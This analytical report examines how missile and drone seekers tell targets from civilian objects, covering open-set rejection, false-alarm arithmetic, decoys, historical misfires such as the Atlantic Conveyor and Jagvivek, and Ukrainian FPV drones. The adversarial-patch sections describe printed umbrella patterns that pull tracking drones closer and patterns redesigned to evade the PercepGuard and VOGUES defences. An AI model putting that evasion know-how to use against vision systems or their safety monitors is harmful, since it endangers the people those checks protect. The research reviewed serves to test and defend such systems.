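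This correction does not help with unknown objects. If a tank gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a tractor gets −8, −9 and −10, the network labels both "tank" with 67% confidence, and a temperature of 2 lowers both figures to 51%. A network can have a low calibration error on its known types and still be badly wrong about tractors, because that error covers only the images in the test set.

### Methods for rejecting unknown objects

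*HOpenCls* (2025) groups the methods into those that calculate a rejection score from a trained network and those that change the training.

The energy score uses information that softmax discards. Engineers sum the exponentials of all the network's scores, which gives the denominator in the softmax formula, and take the logarithm. The energy is the negative of this logarithm, so a familiar object has low energy. In the example, the logarithm is 2.4 for the tank and −7.6 for the tractor, so a threshold of zero would accept the tank and reject the tractor. The method fails when an unknown object gets high scores, as a close lookalike may.

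A distance score compares images by their features, the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. Engineers calculate the average features of each known type, use each average somewhat like a template, and reject a new image if its features are far from all the averages.

OpenMax builds on this idea. For each known type, engineers fit a statistical curve to the largest distances in the training images. The curve gives the probability that a new image is too far to belong to that type, and the software moves part of the type's score to an extra "unknown" type. *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* analyses the two errors that remain in radar images, which are rejecting a known target and accepting an unknown one.

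Engineers can also train the network to give low confidence to examples of objects it should reject. They hope it will then do the same for unknown objects that weren't in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* explains that this is difficult because the range of possible unknown objects is very large.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible types instead of a single label. Engineers run the network on labelled images it did not train on and score how badly its output fits each correct label, for example by subtracting the probability of the correct type from 100%. If this score is below 80% for 95 out of every 100 images, the software lists every type with a probability above 20%. An image with probabilities of 67% for tank, 24% for truck and 9% for car would produce the list "tank or truck".

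The list then includes the correct type for about 95% of new images. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, used this approach on radar images so that users could set the error rate. But the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, as *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. A tractor breaks that condition, and in the example it would also produce the list "tank or truck". The list could never be empty, because one of three softmax probabilities is always at least a third.

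### Results on radar and thermal images

*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tested networks on radar images of military vehicles. The networks had to identify ten types of target and reject everything else. They were trained with three other types as examples of objects to reject, and the remaining types appeared only in the test.

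The training pushed the features of targets towards large values and those of confusers towards zero. The software then rejected any image whose features were too small overall. Flynn and colleagues tried this with one network and with the average output of 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Separation was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen confuser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

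| Training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy when confusers must also be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 1 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 25 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

With 25 networks and some real images, accuracy fell from 92% to 74% once the test included confusers, which are objects outside the target library. Much of the loss came from confusers that the networks misclassified as one of two particular target types. Combining the networks differently raised accuracy to 76%.

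Real training images, which are hard to get for an enemy's vehicles, made far more difference than extra networks. When the training images were all simulated, averaging 25 networks worsened the results, probably because the networks made the same errors.

The 74% may also be optimistic, because Flynn and colleagues used images of confusers to find the threshold that best separated them from targets. A force would have to set its threshold without knowing which confusers the weapon would meet.

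Distance to the target has a large effect in thermal images. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) trained networks on five randomly chosen vehicle types out of eight and used the other three as unknowns. The eight included tanks, a pickup and a sport vehicle. The table shows AUROC on thermal images, converted to the same scale as before.

| Rejection method | 1 kilometre | 3 kilometres |
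|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.861 |
| OpenMax | 0.939 | 0.870 |
| Separate yes-or-no classifier for each type | 0.963 | 0.875 |

The third method, the paper's own, beat plain softmax by about two points at one kilometre and by less than two at three kilometres. Every method scored seven to nine points lower at the longer range, so a better rejection method would not have made up for the smaller image of the vehicle. The paper's method helped more on the combined task of naming the known vehicles and rejecting the others. With the ranges mixed, it labelled 86.4% of thermal images correctly, against 78.1% for softmax and 81.4% for OpenMax.

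*Detection and Discrimination of Targets in Infrared Imagery* (Cuellar, 2026) describes a method called SCOUR that separates unknown objects with a threshold on a single score. On the same collection of thermal images, SCOUR matched or beat other leading methods and kept its accuracy on known types.

Researchers disagree about whether better networks will solve the problem of objects outside the target library. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained classifiers on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicles. With more training examples, the classifiers became significantly better at detecting the other three vehicles. The gain did not extend to other kinds of unknown image.

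Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that stronger networks can make the problem worse. They tested unknown objects that closely resemble known ones, in collections that included birds and aircraft. Methods with a single threshold widely accepted these lookalikes with high confidence. Their alternative checks whether there is enough evidence for the specific type the network named, which substantially reduced these errors. The two findings are compatible, since adding examples of known vehicles is a different change from using a more powerful network, but neither paper tested a seeker.

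None of these recent tests compared a template matcher with a deep network on the same confusers. Novak's 88% and the AUROC figures from Flynn and Safaei measure different things on different vehicles, so they do not show which method is safer with unknown objects.

### When most vehicles are not targets

A recogniser that rejects most unknown objects can still produce mostly false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a target, and the recogniser accepts 95% of targets and 5% of other vehicles. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it would accept 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of those 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be real.

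The calculation is the same for a template matcher and a neural network because it uses only the two error rates and the share of targets. At the sharpest resolution, Novak's matcher accepted about 96% of the library vehicles and 12% of the confuser images. If one vehicle in 100 were a target and the rest resembled that mix of confusers, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

A much larger share of alarms is real where targets are common. If 90 of every 100 vehicles in an armoured column are targets, more than 99% of the alarms are real for the recogniser that flags 95% of targets and 5% of other vehicles. In a test set with equal numbers of targets and confusers, 95% of its alarms would be real. A developer could therefore truthfully report 95% for a weapon whose alarms would be false five times out of six on an ordinary road.

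### Raising the threshold

Setting the threshold so high that the weapon attacks only when the match is very strong reduces false alarms, but the weapon also misses more targets. The next table estimates how many it would miss with a recogniser that has an AUROC of 0.952, the best result in Flynn's test. The estimates assume that one vehicle in 100 is a target and that the scores of targets and other vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not.

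| Targets missed | Other vehicles accepted | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 4% |
| 25% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 35% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 67% |

The recogniser would have to miss half of the targets for a third of its alarms to be real. A recogniser that accepts 95% of targets and 5% of other vehicles has an AUROC of 0.99, calculated by the same method, so the 16% in the earlier example was optimistic.

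A force might accept missing three targets out of four to avoid hitting a bus if its missiles are cheap and can return or destroy themselves harmlessly. But the weapon would then be much less useful for finding targets, and its users would have a reason to lower the threshold again.

A high threshold also rejects some kinds of real targets more often than others. At the same threshold, Novak's matcher rejected 15% of the images of a T-72 with fuel drums on the back and accepted 23% of the HMMWV images. A stricter threshold would have excluded more HMMWVs, but also more of the modified tanks. Lookalikes of the kind Chen, Xiao and Fang studied are even harder to exclude, because they can score as high as real targets.

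A seeker can also look at a vehicle more than once, but the errors in successive images are not independent. If a tractor's shape resembles a tank's from one side, the next frame will probably produce the same mistake. If the errors were independent, requiring two looks to agree would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25% and raise the share of alarms that are real from 16% to 78%. A second sensor that measures something else, such as height, gives a more independent check, and engineers can add one to either kind of seeker.

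## Trials with flares, decoys and adversarial patches

In combat, the people under attack try to make the seeker accept something else as the target or reject the target altogether. The buses, tractors and trees in the earlier tests were not meant to deceive it. Crews have used deception against rule-based seekers for decades, and researchers have now tried it on neural networks.

### Flares, chaff, smoke and dummies

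A flare is a burning decoy that an aircraft or ship releases to draw a heat-seeking missile away. A seeker that accepts anything hot enough will accept a flare, which may be brighter than the target. Chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, misleads radar seekers by producing a false echo. Dummy vehicles copy a real vehicle's size and outline, so they can match a stored template and fool a person, though a cold dummy would fail a minimum heat requirement.

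Smoke hides the target instead of imitating it, so a better recognition method does not help if the radiation never reaches the sensor. Infrared passes through some smoke better than visible light does. In simulated attacks on an armoured vehicle, published by SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, a tracker predicted the vehicle's position while smoke hid it, and the missile steered towards that position.

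Engineers gave heat seekers extra rules for rejecting flares. Other studies published by SPIE describe several of them.

| What the seeker checks | How a flare differs from the target |
|---|---|
| Brightness in two infrared bands | It gives off a different mix of wavelengths |
| How fast the brightness rises | It lights up suddenly |
| Motion | It follows a different path from a fast aircraft |
| Shape | It forms a cloud without a ship's proportions |

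*Optical flow assisted IRCCM algorithm for sea skimming anti-ship missile systems* (2018) describes a rule for anti-ship missiles that uses vertical movement in the image, which can reveal a decoy, with brightness as a supporting check.

These rules made flares less effective but not useless. In simulations of shoulder-fired missiles, the seeker's check for rising brightness significantly lowered an aircraft's chance of escape when it released flares in response to a launch. Releasing the flares earlier significantly raised that chance. A missile that follows a decoy may go on to hit something else, as happened with the container ship Atlantic Conveyor in the Falklands War.

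*The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, reports that ships' infrared decoys succeeded well over 90% of the time until seekers began to reject them. The thesis puts their current success rate at 35% to 58%, or 85% when the ship also dazzles the seeker with a beam of infrared energy.

### Neural networks against ship decoys

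Researchers had used a small neural network to reject decoys before Westlake began. Their Neural Network Tracker first separated bright objects from the background with a threshold. It then measured six features of each object's shape, which the network used to label the object "ship" or "decoy". The missile steered for the middle of the largest ship.

In simulated attacks, the tracker was 99.3% effective against conventional decoys. Its effectiveness fell to 42% when the researchers adjusted the decoys' brightness and launch conditions to work better against it.

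The network was trained on images from the same simulation software used to test it, so the first figure measures its performance against decoys much like those in its training data. The second measures its performance when an opponent deliberately makes the inputs differ from that data. A force that had seen only the first figure would have badly overestimated the missile's performance.

Westlake, however, attributes the failure to the brightness threshold, a handwritten step that merged overlapping objects into one, so learning was probably not the main cause. The network then received a shape that differed slightly from a ship's and could reject a real ship as a decoy. A network that processes the whole image might avoid this mistake.

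The 42% figure also casts some doubt on the estimate that decoys now succeed 35% to 58% of the time. If the tracker succeeded in 42% of attacks, the decoys succeeded in the other 58%, and Westlake cites the same earlier work for both figures. The top of the range may therefore come from this simulation rather than from missiles in service.

*Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2020 summary of Westlake's research, explains that decoys and similar countermeasures remained effective against modern infrared missiles in simulations. The project, funded by the missile maker MBDA, aimed to use deep learning to make seekers more resistant to them.

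Westlake trained a detector called YOLOv3 on IRShips, a set of 972,000 artificial infrared images of nine warships and one civilian ship. The test used 940 real infrared images of a frigate against a cluttered background. The measure was the F-score:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of ships found and precision is the share of detections that are correct. A detector that found 90% of the ships, with 99% of its detections correct, would have an F-score of about 0.94.

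YOLOv3 scored 0.818 when trained only on artificial images. Adding 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships, and training the network to classify whole pictures as well as find ships in them, raised the score to 0.945. *Deep learning for automatic target recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and Jackman, 2020) had reported similarly good results on real infrared video, with 99% average precision and 93% recall.

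This is good evidence that a network can find a warship in clutter without real infrared training images, but the test did not measure how well the network copes with decoys. The thesis lists adding infrared countermeasures to the training images as future work. Its benchmarks compared the network with other neural networks, so they do not measure an improvement over rules or templates.

Westlake was more confident in the caption to *Artificially Intelligent Targeting* (2020), an image from the same project, which describes the algorithm as "even robust" against infrared countermeasures but gives no figures. The thesis predicts that the next generation of seekers will be "impervious to confusion by soft-kill countermeasures" (those that mislead a missile without destroying it). The Neural Network Tracker's fall from 99.3% to 42% is a reason to doubt this prediction until someone tests such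 a seeker against decoys that an opponent has had time to adapt.

### Small changes to an image

A neural network can also fail because of patterns that don't resemble any real object. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute such patterns by adjusting an image to increase the network's error, much as training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, define the altered image as

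$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the network, and $L$ measures how wrong its answer is. The altered image $\tilde{x}$ is the one with the largest error among all images whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255, about 3% of the full range, and a person may not notice the difference.

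Template matchers are also sensitive to such changes, but for them a short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose brightness in the image varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10% of the full range, and an opponent can change each pixel by up to 3%. The normalised cross-correlation must then stay within these limits:

| Original match score | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
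|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the matcher would always accept the perfect match and always reject the object that first scored 0.3. It might reject the target that first scored 0.8, so template matching is not immune, but engineers can calculate this range before the weapon is used. A deep network has no equally simple limit, because each layer can amplify a small change from the one before. Researchers have developed methods that guarantee a limit for some networks, mostly classifiers.

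Wickramasinghe and colleagues studied networks that recognise vehicles and ships in radar images. They used adversarial training, in which the software alters each training image to cause the largest error it can find and then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Networks trained this way are more robust but often have to be larger, which is a problem for a missile with limited computing power. The researchers made the trained networks up to 18.3 times smaller while keeping the loss of robustness within a set tolerance.

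The tests were entirely digital. An opponent normally can't edit the image inside a missile, and would have to change how a vehicle reflects radar so that the desired pattern appeared after processing. The pattern would also have to keep working despite noise and changes in viewing angle. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel may not help much against a patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, so engineers would need to test resistance to patches separately.

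### A printed pattern against tracking drones

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed computed patterns on umbrellas and tested them against drones that use a camera to follow a chosen person.

These drones track a chosen person visually. A neural network compares each new frame with a stored picture of the person and draws a box around the best match. If the box shrinks, as it would if the person were moving away, the software flies the drone closer. The printed patterns made the network draw a smaller box inside the umbrella, so the drone approached.

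Xie and colleagues first tested four networks whose inner workings they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size. The printed patterns brought the drone within 9 metres in every trial and within 6 metres in almost every trial. These results overstate the patterns' effect, because the trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and the drone was sometimes within the limit already. Of the six patterns, only the two designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it within half a metre, and they did so in every trial.

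The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Came within half a metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already within | Already within | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already within | Already within | 80% |

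A result of 60% from only ten flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The trial is still good evidence that a printed pattern can affect a commercial product outside a laboratory, even when the attacker has no access to the product's software.

The patterns worked well within 20 metres. Tests with high-resolution phone video suggested they might work at 30 or 40 metres, but a seeker that recognises a vehicle from kilometres away would receive far less detail from a pattern of that size.

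The experiment also has limited relevance to weapons because the pattern pulled the camera drone closer. That makes a camera drone easier to catch, but a one-way attack drone is already trying to reach its target, so a protective pattern would have to make it lose the target or steer elsewhere. The experiment does show that a learned tracker can be vulnerable even when a person has chosen the target and the software never has to classify it.

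### Unknown networks and defences

Before printing the umbrellas, Xie and colleagues tested their patterns digitally on video. They counted the frames in which the tracker's box shrank to within the umbrella while its confidence score stayed high, and averaged the results over stricter and looser definitions of success. For comparison, they tried plain photographs of the people being tracked.

| Image on the umbrella | Test | Average score |
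|---|---|---|
| Pattern computed for this network | Familiar person and place | 53.6% |
| Pattern computed for this network | New person and new place | 34.0% |
| Human-shaped or similar simpler pattern | A different network | 13.1% |
| Pattern designed to work as the drone approaches | A different network | 4.0% |
| Photograph of the person | Familiar person and place | 36.0% |
| Photograph of the person | New person and new place | 12.6% |

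The patterns worked fairly well on new people and in new places but poorly on new networks. The pattern that transferred best averaged 18.2% on other networks, about half the score of a plain photograph of the right person. If an opponent knows who the drone is following but not which network it uses, a traditional dummy may be the better choice.

The pattern that transferred best to other networks looked like a standing person, and it was the only one that deceived all three commercial drones. Xie and colleagues suggest that this resemblance helped it transfer. They did not fly the commercial drones against a plain photograph, so the computed details may have added little.

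A low transfer rate protects a weapon only while its network stays secret. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a commercial drone and reverse-engineer it. An army could try the same with a captured missile. Missiles in a production batch normally carry the same frozen weights, so a pattern that worked on one would probably work on the others until engineers retrained the network.

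Defences performed much better against attackers who had not prepared for them. PercepGuard, for example, checks whether the tracking box moves and changes size as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the original patterns, but in only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned them to pass the check. The new patterns shrank the box about as effectively as the originals.

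Another defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and checks the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% when the patterns were redesigned. An ordinary umbrella also set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, so a weapon that abandoned its attack at every alarm could be stopped with one.

Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for this kind of tracker. They considered one defence built for trackers, which cleans each frame before the network uses it, too slow for a drone in flight.

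### Whether a patch is another decoy

Flares and patches both work because a seeker identifies its target by a measurable sign that something else can also produce. When engineers add checks against either, opponents adapt to them. The heat seekers' extra rules and the tracking defences each lost much of their value this way.

Decoys that deceive a machine but would not deceive its operator have existed as long as heat-seeking missiles. A flare doesn't look like an aircraft to a person, and chaff doesn't look like a ship. An adversarial patch also need not resemble the target to a human eye, although this has been proposed as one difference between patches and earlier decoys.

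A more important difference is how easily engineers can foresee the deception. They can predict from a minimum heat limit that a flare will pass it, but they cannot tell from a deep network's weights which pattern will shrink its tracking box. They have to search for such patterns by computer, and if they find none, a better search may still succeed. This supports the claim that learned seekers fail in a new way, although it does not mean that they fail more often.

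None of these experiments used a patch against a missile seeker, and the strongest results required a copy of the network. Conventional decoys have worked against real missiles whose designs the defenders did not fully know. On present evidence, adapted flares and dummies are at least as great a concern for forces using learned seekers as computed patterns are.

Patches could nevertheless endanger civilians in a way that flares do not. Researchers in another study published by SPIE trained a network to distinguish types of military and civilian ships and examined whether specially designed camouflage could confuse it. If a pattern could make the network classify a warship as a merchant vessel, even though a person would still recognise it as a warship, an attacking force would have reason to distrust the label "civilian". Real merchant ships would then lose the protection that better recognition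 was meant to give them.

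## The service record of seekers without machine learning

Engineers can read a handcrafted seeker's rules, so they can foresee many of the objects it will wrongly accept as targets. The weapon may still be unpredictable in use, because the people who fire it may not know what is in front of it. The public records of two anti-ship missiles, an anti-tank missile and a cluster munition are detailed enough to examine.

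### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two radar-guided Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The container ship Atlantic Conveyor was hit and caught fire, and 12 people died, according to the official despatch in The London Gazette (1982).

In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), who had served on the ship as an officer, reconstructed the attack from the inquiry report, ships' logs and witness accounts. The pilots saw one smaller ship and two large ones on their radar and chose the largest, which was probably the aircraft carrier Hermes. The missiles flew towards its expected position and switched on their seekers about five miles away to look for a suitably large radar target.

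The frigate Ambuscade was in between and fired chaff. Brooks thinks the missiles briefly locked on to a chaff cloud, flew through it and had to search again. Hermes and the container ship Atlantic Conveyor were ahead of them. Hermes had turned its bow towards the missiles and was trailing its own chaff, while Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff and was turning its side towards them. A ship usually returns a stronger radar echo from the side, so Atlantic Conveyor may have looked like the larger target.

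British officers had agreed that both carriers and Atlantic Conveyor would turn end-on to any Exocet to make themselves less visible to its radar seeker. But the flagship ordered Atlantic Conveyor onto a course of 040 degrees, at right angles to the direction of the attack. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, since a turn of 40 degrees, rather than a course of 040, would have pointed the ship's stern at the missiles.

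Parts of this account are inference. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, believed the pilots had aimed at Ambuscade, but he and Brooks agree that the missiles searched for a new target after passing through the chaff.

The seeker seems to have worked as designed. Its rule favoured a large echo, which a container ship can produce as well as a carrier, and the pilots had chosen their target from much the same information. Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters and cluster bombs for the British force, so the missiles hit a ship that was part of the war. But a rule based on size would also have selected a neutral merchant ship of similar size in the same place.

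### Jagvivek, 1988

In December 1988 a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old target ship near Hawaii. The missile hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek instead and killed a crewman. The Navy said the jet had fired the missile so near the freighter's course that the seeker homed on the wrong ship, according to Deseret News' *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1* (1988).

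A Harpoon flies to the target's estimated position and then turns on its radar seeker, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site. In the year of the accident, Boone and Steinberg wrote that missile engineers could already detect and track a target that appears as a single point, but that choosing between ships by type was still a research problem. The Harpoon's seeker therefore probably accepted any echo that looked like a ship.

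A Navy spokesman told the *Los Angeles Times* that the crew fired from beyond visual range of both ships (*Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, 1988). He gave the missile's nominal range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles per hour, so even its longest flight would take less than six minutes. A freighter at 15 knots would cover less than two miles in that time. Jagvivek must therefore have been close to the danger area when the missile left the aircraft, which suggests that the main fault was in the decision to launch or in the checks that the area was clear.

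It is unclear who made that mistake. The Navy had closed the area to shipping and announced the exercise four days earlier. The freighter's captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the impact. Both newspaper reports appeared before the Navy's inquiry finished.

A person chose the target in this case, but if another ship is also in the seeker's view, the seeker may select between them. Homing munitions generally cannot be recalled once fired (Lipton, *New York Times*, 2023), so the crew usually can't correct the seeker's selection.

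### Brimstone and the rules of engagement

Britain designed the Brimstone missile during the Cold War for use against armoured formations, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. An aircraft fired the original version towards an area, where the missile's radar seeker searched for armoured vehicles. According to SIPRI, the seeker could reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings.

The crew could also limit the search. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists settings for where the missile starts and stops searching and when it destroys itself. SIPRI explains that the operator has to judge before launch whether the search area contains civilians or friendly forces.

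That is easier on a battlefield full of tanks than in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where Britain was fighting insurgents. The original radar seeker was "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for those conflicts, according to FlightGlobal (2011). In 2008 the Royal Air Force obtained urgent funding for a new seeker that would put a person in the loop and reduce the risk of targeting errors (FlightGlobal, 2008). It added laser guidance, which let the crew identify a target and direct the missile to it.

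None of these reports describes a Brimstone hitting the wrong target. The problem was that the rules of engagement required more than recognising an armoured vehicle, however reliably the seeker did it. A more accurate classifier would not have shown the crew who was inside a vehicle or standing next to it.

Laser guidance also seems to have widened the range of targets, without any machine learning. MBDA, the manufacturer, said the new version had hit tanks, pickup trucks carrying rocket launchers and the antenna of a coastal radar. A person probably picked out the antenna, since it is not an armoured vehicle. MBDA also claimed a mission success rate of more than 98%, but the figure does not separate laser-guided shots from radar searches, so it is weak evidence of how well the original seeker worked.

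### Sensor-fuzed weapons in Iraq and Yemen

The projectiles of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon fire at objects that meet set thresholds for heat and height. American B-52 crews first used the CBU-105 version in combat on 2 April 2003, when they dropped six on a column of Iraqi tanks south of Baghdad. Burnham's *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb* reports that, according to officials, the strike destroyed the tanks. The weapon was made for this situation, in which a crew had already identified a group of military vehicles.

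A Saudi-led coalition later used the CBU-105 in at least six air strikes in Yemen, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016). The organisation campaigns for a ban on cluster munitions, but it supports its account with site visits, photographs and weapon remnants. It found no evidence of armoured vehicles at any of the strike locations, although a Saudi military spokesman had said that the coalition used the weapons against them.

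In April 2015, one strike landed near the village of al-Amar on market day, when hundreds of people were there. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2015) reports that the nearest military site known to residents was two to three kilometres away. The strike wounded two or three people, and witnesses disagreed about whether one of them was a fighter.

It is uncertain whether the projectiles recognised anything as a target. They are designed to explode above the ground and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, detonate at a preset time if they find no target. A resident of al-Amar heard no explosions in the air, but heard about 15 small ones over the next two hours and about 20 more the following day. Delays that long suggest that the projectiles were faulty rather than that they mistook something for a target. In at least three attacks, including this one, projectiles were still attached to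 the canisters that should have released them.

The choice of area was a separate problem, because limits on heat and height offer little protection in a village with civilian vehicles. In December 2015 a CBU-105 strike on the port of Hodaida injured a woman and two children in their homes, though what the projectiles had detected is unknown. The United States had sold the weapons on condition that buyers not use them where civilians were known to be present. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Textron, said that a drop too close to civilians "is not supposed to happen", but the weapon's recognition rule could not prevent one.

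### Limits on place and time

SIPRI's 2017 survey shows how much the older weapons depended on such conditions. It identified 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting.

| What the system did | Number |
|---|---|
| Could engage targets without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helped a person decide | 50 |
| Helped a person decide, but may also have been able to engage by itself | 31 |
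| Found targets but was unarmed, or its armament was unknown | 24 |

SIPRI called the recognition technology in these systems "rather rudimentary". The software could not detect civilians near a target. SIPRI did not consider this a fundamental problem for many of the systems, because either a person made the decision or civilians were unlikely to be present. Most of the 49 systems that could attack targets on their own protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles.

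SIPRI's count excludes missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fuzed munitions because collecting the data would have required a separate study. In a separate discussion of guided munitions, SIPRI found that the vast majority only pursued targets that people had assigned. It considered Brimstone the only guided munition then in service that could select targets within an area.

The history of these weapons supports SIPRI's explanation. The Navy closed the range near Hawaii because a missile might hit a passing ship, and the Royal Air Force changed Brimstone when it could no longer assume that the search area would contain mainly military vehicles. The CBU-105 allows the closest to a direct comparison, since crews dropped it both on a tank column and on places near civilians. That comparison is still weak, because the two cases involved different air forces and the reports come from American officials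 in one case and campaigners in the other.

Engineers could have foreseen the kind of mistake made in both ship cases. Anyone who knew that the Harpoon homed on ships could predict that it might accept a freighter, but could not tell from the seeker's design whether a freighter would be there. A readable rule therefore helps a force avoid accidents only if the force also knows or controls what is in the area. This partly supports the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that commanders can plan around predictable failures. The Royal Air Force did so with Brimstone, but a commander can also ignore such failures.

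Much of the older weapons' safety may have come from limits such as a bounded search area or a self-destruct timer, rather than from handcrafted recognition. These limits work the same way whether the seeker uses templates or a neural network, so a force would have to compare both kinds of recogniser under the same limits to find out which is safer. It would also have to check that users did not relax the limits because they trusted the newer seeker more.

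### Hit rates and missing cases

The most systematic combat record is for anti-ship missiles. In *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, Schulte (1994) collected records of attacks from 1967 onwards and calculated how often the missiles hit.

| Type of target | All attacks | Attacks after 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not defend itself | 91% | 98% |
| Could have defended itself but did not | 68% | 63% |
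| Defended itself | 26% | 45% |

Schulte also found that decoys and similar measures defeated every missile that alert crews used them against. That finding does not account for missiles that go on to hit another ship, as the Atlantic Conveyor case shows. Chaff may save only the ship that fires it, and Schulte's chronology lists the attack on Ambuscade and the sinking of Atlantic Conveyor as separate entries.

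These figures also count hits on unintended targets. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, an Indian boat sent to attack shore targets at Karachi fired two Styx missiles. One struck an oil tank and the other sank a British merchant ship. Schulte counts both as hits. A high hit rate could therefore include many strikes on the wrong ship.

The US Defense Department uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that damages people or objects its operators did not mean to target. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons lists decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. To calculate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many weapons a military fired, each one's intended target and what each one hit.

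The public record rarely includes all three. Human Rights Watch's *Appendix D* reproduces an official count of 88 CBU-105s used in Iraq in 2003, which carried 3,520 projectiles, but it does not record what they struck. The Harpoon has one well-documented accident, but no public total of comparable firings. Even 100 firings without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

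Reports also differ on basic facts. Jagvivek was 250 feet long according to *Deseret News* and 550 feet according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Burnham reported that the first CBU-105 strike used six bombs, while Aviation Week's *USAF* cites a military report of two.

Governments have kept some of the best evidence secret. Schulte's thesis was restricted to US government agencies and their contractors until 2009, and Britain did not declassify its briefing to the prime minister on the Atlantic Conveyor attack until 2012, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*. Some witness statements from the inquiry are still closed, according to the catalogue entry in The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* (1982). The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The Jagvivek accident became public within a day because it killed a civilian on a foreign ship. A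 missile that homed on the wrong object and fell into an empty sea might never have been reported.

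## What is observed of attack drones in Ukraine and Russia

Both armies in Ukraine use cheap attack drones that carry machine-learning software. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. News reports often use "AI targeting" both for visual tracking of an object that the pilot has marked and for target classification, in which the software identifies an object as a tank, a truck or a person. A drone needs some form of classification to search for a type of target by itself, but most of the well-documented drones track a target that the pilot has chosen.

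### From the pilot's choice to the loss of the radio link

Ukrainian forces call the final approach "last-mile navigation". *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the sequence in VGI-9, which drone makers say is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and activates the lock. The software then steers the drone toward the selected point. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link lasts. If jamming or a hill cuts the link, the drone continues alone, and the pilot can no longer correct or stop it.

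FPV pilots lock a drone onto a target much as Maverick crews in the 1970s marked a patch of contrast for the missile to follow. In both cases a person decides what the object is. But a Maverick crew locked on before launch, while an FPV pilot locks on in flight, when the drone is near the target. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera.

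The pilot has already chosen the target, so a drone that works this way is not an autonomous weapon under the "select and engage" definition, even if it loses contact with the pilot for the last part of the flight.

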